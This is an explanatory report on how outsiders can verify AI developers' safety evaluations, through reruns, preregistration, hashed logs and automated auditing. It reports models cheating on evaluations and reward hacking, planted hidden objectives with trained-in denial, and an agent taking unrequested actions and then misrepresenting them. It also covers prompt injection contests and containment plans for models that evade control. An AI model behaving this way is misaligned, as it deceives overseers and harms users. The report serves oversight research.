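*Evaluation Cards* describes a public tool that builds on these records. The tool adds descriptions of the benchmarks, matches different names for the same model, and traces each score to the exact set of questions and scoring rule behind it. A reader can see, for instance, that a score labelled "MATH" comes from a 500-question version of that mathematics benchmark. Each card shows who reported the score and flags missing settings, gaps in a 28-field description of the benchmark, and large disagreements between reporters. The tool gives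 no grades and leaves readers to judge the gaps.

At least one basic setting that an outsider would need to repeat the test was missing from 96.5% of the results. Both the developer and an outsider had reported scores for 180 pairings of a model with a benchmark. In these cases, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied none.

Outsiders could cross-check only about 900 pairings, because the other 98.2% had a single reporter. That reporter was not necessarily the developer. Developer-only reporting was most common for benchmarks of agents (15.1%) and general ability (12.5%), and rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%), where outsiders do more of the testing. Among the pairings with more than one reporter, 7.2% had scores that diverged by more than 5%. But in a narrower set of 181 groups, each containing scores on the same metric from more than one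 organisation, 94 (51.9%) had scores that diverged by more than 5%.

A divergence of this size is weak evidence of dishonesty. The 5% threshold is the same for every benchmark and ignores chance variation, which can exceed 5% on a short test. Differences in testing software can produce much larger gaps. Batzner and colleagues cite LLaMA 65B, an older Meta model whose reported MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 differed because of the software. A reviewer who attributed that 15-point gap to selective reporting would have been wrong, but would still have known which benchmark to examine.

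### Rerunning published scores

The most direct way to check a published score is to repeat the test. Epoch AI did this for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, using one leading model from each of eight developers. No published score differed significantly from Epoch AI's own. OpenAI had reported 85.7% for GPT-5, for example, and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. The largest gap in a developer's favour was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

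This is good evidence against large exaggerations on GPQA, but small ones could have gone undetected. Epoch AI's measurements had standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, so a published score had to be off by roughly 4 to 6 points for the comparison to detect the error. Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch AI's, but six or more would be higher by chance about one time in seven. The average difference was only 0.7 points.

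Mistral had published no GPQA result for its Mistral Large model, so for one of the eight scores Epoch AI used a figure of 48.6% from a third party, which Mistral had endorsed. Epoch AI's own run gave 51.3%. An outsider who knows which benchmark to run and can use the model can produce a missing score without waiting for the developer to publish one.

Reruns on public questions are less convincing when a model may have seen the questions in training. Private questions avoid this, but a developer may refuse to hand over its model, and the tester may not want to hand over the questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Both sides approved the code, then sent the encrypted prompts and the model into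 a secure enclave, a protected area of Google's hardware that kept each side's material confidential from the other. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. With the developer's cooperation, reviewers could test other declared categories in the same way.

A successful rerun confirms one score for one version of a model under one set of conditions. It does not show which other tests the developer ran. Llama 4 Maverick passed Epoch AI's check despite the switch of versions at its launch. Its GPQA score could be accurate even if the results reported with it were misleading as a set.

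### Grading companies on published evidence

Reviewers also apply fixed lists to companies' safety practices. In August 2026 Guidelight AI Standards, a non-profit founded by two former OpenAI employees, graded five companies on six practices, including how they contain and monitor their models and how much outside review they allow. It based the grades on dozens of reports about the companies' practices. According to La Nación's *De OpenAI a Meta*, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google a D+, xAI a D− and Meta an F.

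Grading each practice separately showed a gap that the overall grades would have hidden. Anthropic shared the top overall grade, but Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic and Meta received the lowest grades for publishing a containment plan. Guidelight defines this plan as a protocol, prepared in advance, for responding to a model that tries to evade human control. The plan sets out which access rights the company will revoke, who may keep working with the model, and when to shut it down completely.

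Google objected that the report did not reflect all of its safety measures, but did not answer when asked whether it had an unpublished containment plan. OpenAI said it had already used its procedure for restricting a model's access, pausing its work and shutting it down. Meta declined to say whether it had an internal plan and pointed to its system for assessing AI risks.

Google's objection reflects a real limit of the method, since a company with an excellent unpublished plan would get the same grade as one with no plan. But the exchange also supports the case for fixed categories. When asked about one named practice, OpenAI responded with a description, and there is now a public record that Google and Meta did not answer. Their silence does not prove that they lack a plan. According to Inc. Russia, the privacy and AI lawyer Lily Li thinks companies hold back partly because they could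 be sued for false advertising if they broke a specific public commitment. A company with a good plan might therefore stay silent too. Grossman and Milgrom excluded this possibility by assuming that disclosure costs nothing.

The choice of categories can also change the ranking. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators, which extend to current harms, governance and information sharing. Anthropic again came top, with a C+, but Meta received a D+ and xAI an F, whereas Guidelight ranked xAI above Meta. Meta would therefore benefit from citing the Index and xAI from citing Guidelight, which is a practical reason for someone other than the developers to set the categories.

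## The case for plans and records fixed before the results are known

A reviewer cannot tell from a list of required categories how many results a developer obtained in each. Advocates of preregistration therefore want reviewers to have a plan written in advance, or a log of the tests the developer ran, to compare with the system card. With a complete log of the hypothetical developer's 40 evaluations, a reviewer could request the 28 unpublished results by name. Medical researchers have made such comparisons since the 1980s and have found selective reporting that readers could not detect from the published articles.

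### Antidepressant trials in the regulator's files

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, studied trials of 12 antidepressants that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 1987 and 2004. The agency's files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The researchers searched databases and reference lists for a journal article matching each trial, and asked the manufacturer if they found none. They then compared each article with the FDA's verdict on the trial.

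| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive against the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

A doctor who read every article would have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently positive. The FDA judged only 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive. The drugs' average advantage over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the articles and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the published figure was about a third too high. Every drug was still more effective than placebo when the researchers pooled the FDA's data.

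The 11 articles that contradicted the FDA show how authors can report selectively within a single trial. In each case, the main outcome named in the protocol showed no significant effect, and the authors highlighted a favourable result as if it were the main one. Nine of the articles omitted the planned result.

The comparison was possible because of how the FDA collects evidence. A company must register every trial it intends to use to support an application, along with a protocol for collecting and analysing the data. It must later submit the results obtained by those methods, with raw data that the FDA's statisticians reanalyse. Because the company has to register a trial before it knows the outcome, the files contain failures as well as successes. Outsiders could also get the files. The FDA had posted its reviews of the four newer drugs online, and colleagues of the researchers had obtained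 reviews of the other eight through freedom-of-information requests.

The published articles alone would probably not have been enough to reveal selective reporting. Turner and colleagues note that no known statistical test can reliably detect it or rule it out. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* plotted the published trials of the same 12 drugs to see whether small trials showed unusually large benefits, a common warning sign of selective reporting, and found no such pattern for any drug.

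The FDA's list showed that results were missing from journals, and its analyses showed that nearly all the missing results were unfavourable. Journals published 97% of the positive trials and 39% of the others, a gap that is hard to explain unless the results affected publication. But Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held back manuscripts or journals had rejected them. An AI developer publishes its own system cards, so the same pattern in its records would be more direct evidence that the developer had reported selectively.

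### Switched outcomes and the journals' response

A register is of little use unless someone checks published results against it. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They listed the outcomes that each trial's investigators had planned to measure, using a protocol dated before the trial began or, failing that, an entry in a public register. They then looked for each outcome in the article and accepted any change that its authors had declared.

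Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had undeclared discrepancies. Trial authors correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial without disclosing that these were new.

Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every one. *The Lancet* published 16 of 20, after an average delay of 150 days, while the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* posted all seven of theirs online. Only one article, in the *BMJ*, received a formal correction to its outcomes. All five journals were publicly listed as endorsing a guideline that requires authors to report every planned outcome. The *New England Journal* replied that it had never required authors to comply, and that interested readers could compare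 the documents themselves. The comparison took the team one to seven hours per trial.

These discrepancies do not show that authors switched outcomes to hide bad results. The team chose not to comment on motives and did not assess whether the missing outcomes were unfavourable. It does cite a 2015 review of eight studies on this question, in which switching favoured statistically significant results in half of the trials. A register of AI evaluations would likewise need people with time to check it and someone with the power to demand corrections.

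### Registering an AI evaluation with PREP-Eval

Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, adapt preregistration to AI. They complain that recent system cards from the largest developers contain very little about why the developer chose its benchmarks, or whether it tested the model on others. Their protocol has six phases:

1. **Goals.** The evaluators explain why they are running the evaluation, name the model and version, and define success, including how much uncertainty they will accept.
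2. **Design.** They survey the available tests, choose among them and justify the choice. The popularity of a benchmark is not a sufficient reason. They also specify the metrics and statistical analysis.
3. **Plan and registration.** They add a timetable, the resources they need and the outputs they expect. They then submit everything so far to a repository that records the date. They may remove sensitive details, and may show the registration to the public or only to a trusted party such as a review board.
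4. **Data collection.** They set up the tests, run a small pilot if they need one, and then run the full evaluation. If the pilot reveals a fault, they may change the plan but must document the change.
5. **Analysis.** They carry out the planned analysis, check its assumptions and investigate surprises, again recording every adjustment.
6. **Conclusions.** They write a final report that explains each departure from the plan, and file it alongside the original registration.

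Evaluators may depart from a registered plan as long as they explain why. A developer that registered five refusals benchmarks and found one faulty could drop it, but its final report would have to name the benchmark and describe the fault. If the developer dropped four without explanation, anyone who compared the report with the plan would notice.

One of the worked examples shows why the date matters. In 2023 a team led by Stephen Casper searched for prompts that would make GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, produce false statements. The team achieved a falsehood rate of 74%, compared with 30% for ordinary prompts. Carro and colleagues later wrote up the study in their format and gave its target as a rate above 70%. Nobody had publicly registered a plan, so readers cannot verify that the target was set before the results were known.

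The protocol covers one evaluation project at a time, and evaluators can follow it without registering all their projects. The hypothetical developer could register 12 evaluations, report each faithfully and run the other 28 unregistered. Carro and colleagues wrote mainly for small and medium-sized teams. They doubt that the protocol can cover everything a large developer does to evaluate a frontier model, and they do not settle who would manage the registrations.

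### Preregistering experiments with AI agents

Even a single evaluation involves many choices that can change its result. Vaccaro (2026) demonstrated this in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* with an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. The experiment had 2,430 versions, which combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a reasonable answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers.

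Vaccaro scored each version on an index where zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. Some of this spread must reflect real differences between models and questions. But a researcher could choose three models and a convenient prompt, then report either that AI anchors like people or that it doesn't anchor at all. Readers couldn't know about the other versions.

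Vaccaro's template requires researchers to settle these choices, or disclose them, before they collect data.

| Choice | What researchers register | Practice it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version and the date of access | Switching versions after seeing results |
| Prompt | The full text, word for word | Rewording until the expected result appears |
| Settings | Randomness, length limits, timeouts and retries | Giving some conditions more room to succeed |
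| Refused or garbled answers | Whether to exclude, retry or count them | Picking the rule that helps the result |
| Scoring | The main outcome, the statistical test and the details of any AI grader | Reporting the best of many metrics |
| Robustness checks | Every model and prompt variant, all of which they must report | Testing six models and reporting three |
| Development history | How many prompts and models they tried, and any early results | Presenting a tuned design as a first attempt |

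Researchers must also attest that they have not begun to collect data. The template still leaves room for judgement. Researchers can register a rule such as "if accuracy in the pilot is below 20%, add 500 tokens of context", and can report unplanned findings if they label them exploratory.

The template is for behavioural experiments, where researchers often write their own prompts and tasks. Benchmarks leave less room to search for a good result, but developers still choose the settings. Some evidence from psychology suggests that preregistration helps. Vaccaro notes that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. This pattern would be expected if preregistration reduced selective reporting, but researchers who volunteer to preregister may also be more careful in other ways.

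### Run logs and hashes

A plan is useful as evidence only if nobody can rewrite it after the results are known. A trusted registry can guarantee this by recording the date and keeping a copy. A developer that wants to keep its plan secret for a while can use a cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash. The same file always produces the same hash, changing a single character produces a completely different one, and there is no publicly known practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

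To commit to a plan, the developer combines it with a long random number r and publishes the hash:

h = H(plan, r)

Later it releases the plan and r, and anyone can recompute h from them to check that it matches. The random number stops outsiders from guessing the contents. Without it, a rival could find a committed score between 0.0 and 100.0 by hashing all 1,001 possible values and seeing which one matched.

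Hashes can also protect a run log, which testing software writes automatically whenever someone starts an evaluation. Each entry gives the date, model, benchmark and settings, followed by the result or the reason the run stopped. The software hashes each entry together with the hash of the entry before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Editing or deleting an old entry changes every hash after it. If the developer publishes the latest hash each week, any later change to earlier entries would create a mismatch that a reviewer with the log would detect.

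However, a hash cannot show that a record is complete. Suppose the hypothetical developer privately runs all 40 evaluations, selects the 12 with the most flattering results, writes a plan that lists only those and publishes its hash. It then reruns the 12 and releases the plan with its system card. The hash matches, and every planned evaluation appears in the card. A reviewer can confirm that the plan has not changed since its hash was published, but learns nothing about the tests the developer ran beforehand or left out. The developer could even publish hashes of several plans and later reveal only the most convenient, unless a registry counted the hashes and required the developer to reveal every plan.

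A run log has a similar weakness. If the developer runs 28 of its 40 evaluations on software that does not write to the log, the 12 logged entries still form a valid chain. To judge whether the log is complete, a reviewer needs the right to inspect other records, such as computing bills or a list of who accessed the model and when, and compare them with the log. A developer that wanted to hide a run would then have to falsify several records consistently.

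### Matching the results to a model

Comparing a plan with a report also assumes that both concern the model people use. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined whether outsiders could match nine companies' published safety evaluations to the models they serve to customers. Seven of the nine published numerical safety results. Only Anthropic named the exact version it had evaluated, and no company offered a way to confirm that the model serving customers was the one described in its published evaluation.

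OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers who build software on the model can request a dated version, such as the one from 7 August 2025, but the card does not identify which dated version produced the results. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases over nineteen months. Anthropic ran its evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7 on the final version, but some of its dangerous-capability scores were the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Reporting the highest score is the cautious choice for a dangerous ability, but that score may not describe the released model.

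Unless the tested version can be reliably matched to the released one, a developer could follow its registered plan exactly on a version that it never releases. Meta's advertised leaderboard score for Llama 4 likewise came from a version that the public could not download. A developer could prevent such a switch by entering a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in the log before testing. Replicate, which hosts models, already identifies each version by a hash of its contents. Customers of a closed model do not have the weights, so they would have to rely on the company or an inspector to check the hash. A hash of the weights would also not reveal changes to the system prompt or safety filters, which can alter how the model behaves.

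Abraham and Bucknall used only public information, and one person did the scoring, although a co-author audited the evidence behind it. They stress that a low score is not evidence of misconduct. Their results show that outsiders cannot rule out a change of model, but not that any company changed models to make its results look better. Six of the nine companies also restrict benchmarking or competitive use in their terms of service, which may limit outsiders who want to run their own tests.

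### Cheap tests, vague plans and secrets

An AI developer can easily run a benchmark in secret, look at the result and then register the test as if it were new, which a drug company would struggle to do with a large trial. The economist John Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low costs make it more necessary, because researchers can try many versions and report only one. Both arguments have merit, because cheap testing makes selective reporting easier and also makes preregistration easier to evade.

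Carro and colleagues hope that public feedback will discourage evaluators from registering finished work, because reviewers may ask for changes that a finished study cannot incorporate. This is a weak deterrent for benchmarks, because the developer can rerun them. A dishonest developer could also abuse Vaccaro's attestation, but it would have to make a false statement that a log or a former employee could later contradict. A stronger safeguard would be for an outside body to keep the test questions secret until the developer had registered its plan and a hash of its model. The developer could not then practise on the questions, though the outside body would need new ones for each round.

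Preregistration also seems ill-suited to development, where teams may run tests thousands of times on intermediate versions and change course in response. Carro and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which tests will guide development and which will judge the finished model. A developer could then write full plans for the final tests and let software log the others. But a team that saw a poor score during development could still omit that benchmark from the final plan, and no one would notice unless they read the log. Goldacre and colleagues needed one to seven hours to check each trial. At that rate, checking 40 evaluations by hand would take 40 to 280 hours. Checking thousands of runs would require plans and results in a format that software can compare.

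Vague plans are a more common problem. If the hypothetical developer registers "an assessment of refusals", it can run five benchmarks, publish the best result and truthfully claim to have followed its plan. Medical registers have the same weakness. Editors at *Annals* complained that entries were often vague or outdated, and Goldacre and colleagues found three different sets of planned outcomes for one trial, all from the same period. They suggest that an article should disclose when its authors failed to specify the outcomes adequately. A registry for AI evaluations could go further and reject any plan that did not name the benchmark, its version, the settings and the number of attempts.

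However, detailed plans can reveal hazardous methods or an unreleased product. Carro and colleagues allow private registration but leave information hazards and trade secrets to future work. Publishing only a hash would protect the details but hide how many tests the developer had planned. As a compromise, developers could publish a numbered list of titles, such as "biological risk, test 3 of 5", and hash everything else. If the system card then contained only one biological result, readers would know that four were missing without learning anything about pathogens.

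None of these measures would help with unplanned discoveries. Vaccaro accepts that some of the field's most important findings came from unplanned exploration, and wants researchers to remain free to report them. But a developer that discovers something alarming by accident, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, can also stay silent without breaking its plan.

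## The case for open-ended behavioural testing

A developer can choose not to report an alarming behaviour, but anyone who tries the released model may still see it. Supporters of behavioural audits therefore want outsiders to examine the model itself.

The hypothetical developer published none of its 15 results on cyberattack, persuasion and deception. An outside auditor could still test for deception by putting the model in a situation where deceiving a user would be useful and observing what it did. This would produce new results, so the auditor would not need the developer's.

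Open-ended testing works even when a developer publishes no safety results. In April 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without the system card that usually accompanies its models. A spokesperson explained that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model" (AllSides, 2025, relaying TechCrunch). A reviewer with a checklist would have had no card to check, but outsiders who tested the model soon found weaknesses in its safeguards.

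Auditors can also notice behaviour that a score doesn't show. A model that exploits a flaw in a task can get the same score as one that solves it. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the institute, a British government body, found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found similar cases in the transcripts of its old evaluations, which record each message and action. There were too many transcripts to read by hand, so CAISI used AI models to search them, and staff then checked each reported case of successful cheating. Some of the tested models had obtained the solutions, and others had gamed the grading. CAISI had collected the transcripts for other purposes and had not planned a test for cheating.

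### How auditors search

In human red-teaming, people try to make a model misbehave and adjust their tactics to its responses. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* describes the Arena, a platform run by the security company Gray Swan. Contestants try to get models, some not yet released, to reveal medical records or reproduce the full lyrics of "Hotel California". One contestant, a 23-year-old security engineer, attempted more than 1,000 challenges in about a year and earned $10,000.

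In March 2026 Gray Swan published the results of a contest in indirect prompt injection, which means hiding malicious instructions in something a model reads, such as a web page. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. With about 21,000 attacks per model, even a very resistant model would probably have failed at some point, so the failure rate is more informative than whether a model failed at all.

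Human attackers are inventive, but their results are hard to compare because they tailor each attack to the model they are testing. OpenAI saves conversations in which red-teamers defeated particular models and replays the same messages to other models. OpenAI (2025) warns that this is not a strict comparison, since another model may have weaknesses that those messages do not probe. For the same reason, replaying old attacks can make a new version look more robust than it is if its developer has trained it to resist them.

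Automated auditing agents can run many more conversations than people can. The best-known public example is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes its main steps:

1. A researcher writes a "seed", a short instruction that describes a situation to explore.
2. An auditor model turns the seed into a scenario. It plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the tested model tries to use.
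3. The auditor continues the conversation over many turns. It can also return to an earlier point and try a different approach.
4. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it against a fixed set of criteria, such as deception or cooperation with harmful requests.

People still need to read the worrying transcripts, because the judge can score a long and complicated conversation wrongly. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 seeds on each tested model with two auditors, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Three judges, including one from Google, then scored each of the 362 transcripts per model. Using judges from rival companies reduces the risk that the scores will favour models from a judge's own company. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on how many seeds invite each kind of misbehaviour.

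In the transcripts, xAI's Grok 4 took actions that nobody had requested and then misrepresented them when questioned, more often than any other model in the comparison. A benchmark that measured unrequested actions and honesty separately might not have shown the connection between them.

In May 2026 Anthropic released Petri 3.0, which lets users change the auditor and the tested model separately and connects to Bloom, a tool for studying one chosen behaviour in depth. Anthropic also handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people would see the tool's results as neutral. The UK AI Security Institute had already used Petri as a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research.

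Auditors can also give two successive versions of a model the same prompts and compare the results. SplxAI, an AI security vendor, did this with over 1,000 simulated test cases and, according to CyberScoop, found GPT-4.1 three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off-topic and allow intentional misuse. OpenAI had said that the new model needed more explicit prompts, but adding OpenAI's recommendations to SplxAI's existing prompt did not solve the problem. A prompt written from scratch for GPT-4.1 might have worked better. A decline this large is a useful lead for a reviewer, because a developer that compared the two versions would probably have noticed it.

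Instead of inventing scenarios, researchers can search users' conversations or the logs of working agents for unwanted behaviour and estimate how common it is. Such studies can find problems that nobody thought to test, but outsiders seldom have the logs, and a rare behaviour may not appear in them. The studies also cannot cover a model that only its developer uses. The six agent incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 all came from training or evaluation, according to NPR's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026).

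### Searching for planted problems

To measure an audit's detection rate, researchers have to know how many problems the model has. Nobody knows this for an ordinary model, so researchers plant a problem in a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task as intended. Four teams investigated the model, and three found the objective. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one model and four teams. Researchers cannot easily collect more results of this kind, because a team that has learned the answer cannot repeat the exercise.

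AI auditors can play the same game repeatedly because they don't remember earlier runs. In July 2025 Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reported that an agent working alone found the same hidden objective in 13% of its attempts. It tended to fixate on its early ideas. When researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The agents relied heavily on tools for examining the model's internal activity and searching its training data, which outsiders often lack. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent, so the success rate may be lower on unfamiliar problems.

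A different agent, designed to explore many behaviours, found seven of ten planted problems. It did so by producing many suspicious transcripts that a person then had to review.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a much larger test. They trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They instilled each behaviour in two ways, using either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, again using two methods, which produced 56 models in all. With the stronger method of training against confessing, the models admitted their behaviour in response to only about 1% to 2% of prompts designed to make them confess, according to the team's summary of the work.

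The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with up to ten guesses. Another AI model counted an investigation as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The most effective addition was a helper model that wrote varied openings for the tested model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Adding it raised the success rate to 58.0%. The hardest group of models had learned their behaviour from conversations and received the stronger training against confession. On this group, the agent's average success rate across all sets of tools was 22.2%.

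These averages combine very different results for different behaviours. With conversation alone, the agent found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but found a tendency to defer to mistaken users in only 17. When it could read transcripts from Petri, it found the deference in 41 investigations but the concern for animals in only 37. Its overall success rate fell to 30.9%, partly because it spent its time following up possible problems flagged by Petri and explored less on its own. Petri's default seeds mostly offered chances for sabotage, which had little to do with the planted behaviours. An automated audit can therefore be narrow in scope even if its seeds are not called a benchmark.

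The agent also failed when it had good evidence. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. A tool for reading the model's internal activity pointed to programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never looked for the faked solutions. Another model became more excitable as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

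Sometimes a single lead helped the agent find behaviour it usually missed. Two models gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely noticed this in ordinary conversation. When a tool made the models write messages as if they were the user, they wrote messages from Anthropic researchers, and the agent then checked how the models treated such researchers. With this tool, the agent found the favouritism in 15 of 16 investigations of one model and 14 of 16 of the other.

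### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose that 10% of models have a serious problem and that auditors never raise a false alarm. Of 1,000 models, 100 have the problem. With a detection rate of 50%, auditors catch 50 of them and pass the other 950 models, 50 of which have the problem. A clean audit therefore lowers the probability of a problem from 10% to 50/950, or 5.3%. With a detection rate of 90%, it lowers the probability to 10/910, or 1.1%.

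If π is the probability of a problem before the audit and d is the detection rate, the probability after a clean audit is:

π(1 − d) ÷ [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)]

The planted-problem studies give very different values for d.

| Source of the detection rate | Detection rate | Probability of a problem after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, hidden objective | 13% | 8.8% |
| AuditBench, hardest models | 22.2% | 8.0% |
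| AuditBench, conversation alone | 35.5% | 6.7% |
| Many agents, hidden objective | 42% | 6.1% |
| AuditBench, best tool | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| Human teams, hidden objective | 75% | 2.7% |

In July 2026 the researcher Alexa Pan argued that the evidence for the detection rate of pre-release assessments is weak. The table supports this concern, because the same clean audit could leave a probability of nearly 9% or less than 3%, depending on which study best resembles the audit. It is also unclear whether the planted-problem studies overstate or understate the detection rate. Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find, since narrow training can leave clear traces inside a model. But a team of experts with a stronger auditing model and several weeks would probably do better than Claude Haiku 4.5 did in a short investigation.

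Repeating an audit helps less than the averages suggest. If the agent had a 35.5% chance of finding any given problem in each investigation, 16 independent investigations would miss it about once in 1,000 times. But one AuditBench model was sceptical of AI regulation only when users discussed specific laws, and the agent, using conversation alone, found this in one of 16 attempts. Sixteen more attempts with the same method could easily have found nothing. Changing the method would have helped more, since the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts when a helper model wrote varied openings for the tested model's answers.

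Assuming no false alarms is also generous. All 56 AuditBench models had a planted behaviour, so the headline rates do not measure how often the agent would flag a sound model. If auditors with a detection rate of 50% also flagged 20% of sound models, they would flag 230 of the 1,000 models, and only 50 of those (22%) would have the problem. Reviewers could clear many of the others by reading the transcripts, which is one reason auditors should publish them. Models may also act differently when tested, so a clean audit is weaker evidence of how they behave in ordinary use.

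### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models, with some external safety filters switched off. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) reports Anthropic's findings. An auditing agent held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns with each model. Another AI model scored the conversations, usually with the tested model's identity hidden, and researchers read some of the transcripts.

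GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with clearly harmful requests more often than Anthropic expected, such as requests for drug recipes or help planning attacks. A direct request was usually enough, although the agent had first given the models a system prompt that encouraged cooperation. OpenAI's o3 was more cautious, and overall it did as well as Anthropic's own models or better. No model from either company was severely misaligned, but all except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

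One conversation shows how an open-ended audit can reveal behaviour it was not designed to test. Anthropic had written the seed to test whether a model would protect its existing goals from a change in its instructions. The auditor did not follow the scenario exactly. Posing as a partner in a wealth-management firm, it got GPT-4.1 to recommend risky, high-fee investments for a fictional 68-year-old retired client who had asked for stability. The transcript clearly showed that the model would help to exploit a client, although it provided little evidence about the model's goals.

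OpenAI's tests also found weaknesses in Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy, and were often wrong when they did answer. They were less resistant than o3 and o4-mini to attempts to bypass their safeguards, though some of that difference came from errors in the automated grading. OpenAI valued Anthropic's tests partly because they covered subjects, such as whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour, that were outside the benchmarks OpenAI prioritised.

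Each company still chose the tests it ran, and the two exchanged results before publishing. Bowman and colleagues call their set of 250 seeds fairly arbitrary and say they are uncertain about the tests' precision (the share of reported problems that are real) and recall, or detection rate (the share of real problems that the tests catch). The set-up also put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage because they had to use tools through a text format designed for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with this format in about 6% of transcripts. These errors make the complicated tests of deception and self-preservation harder to interpret, but Anthropic did not believe that they substantially changed the misuse findings. Anthropic published no scores for deception and self-preservation because the auditor often failed to carry out those scenarios as intended and the judge often struggled to follow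 the consequences of what the models did.

### Gray Swan's tracker

The exchange was a single event between two companies. In December 2026 Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public website that compares many developers' models on the same tests. Gray Swan (2026) says it did so partly because much of the data from leading developers' internal safety tests remains private. The tracker has 17 benchmarks, 12 of which the company made with the chipmaker Nvidia.

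iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that in the tracker's first results, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra engaged in reward hacking 0.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* adds that the test used 25 scenarios. With so few, a different selection might change the order of models with similar scores, but the choice of scenarios is unlikely to explain a gap of 62 points.

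Google's models did best on indirect prompt injection. Within 15 attacks, attackers compromised two versions of Gemini 4 in 2.3% and 2.5% of cases, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 94.3%. A company that could choose which of these two tests to publish would be tempted to publish only its better result. Gray Swan removes that choice by running both tests and publishing the results itself.

Gray Swan has ties to some of the developers it evaluates. Forbes reports that its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and that its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. These ties are relevant when OpenAI's model comes top. But Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself, has a published policy on conflicts of interest and lets others examine the results. Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection despite the company's partnership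 with Gray Swan, though that test was not one of the 12 that Nvidia helped to make.

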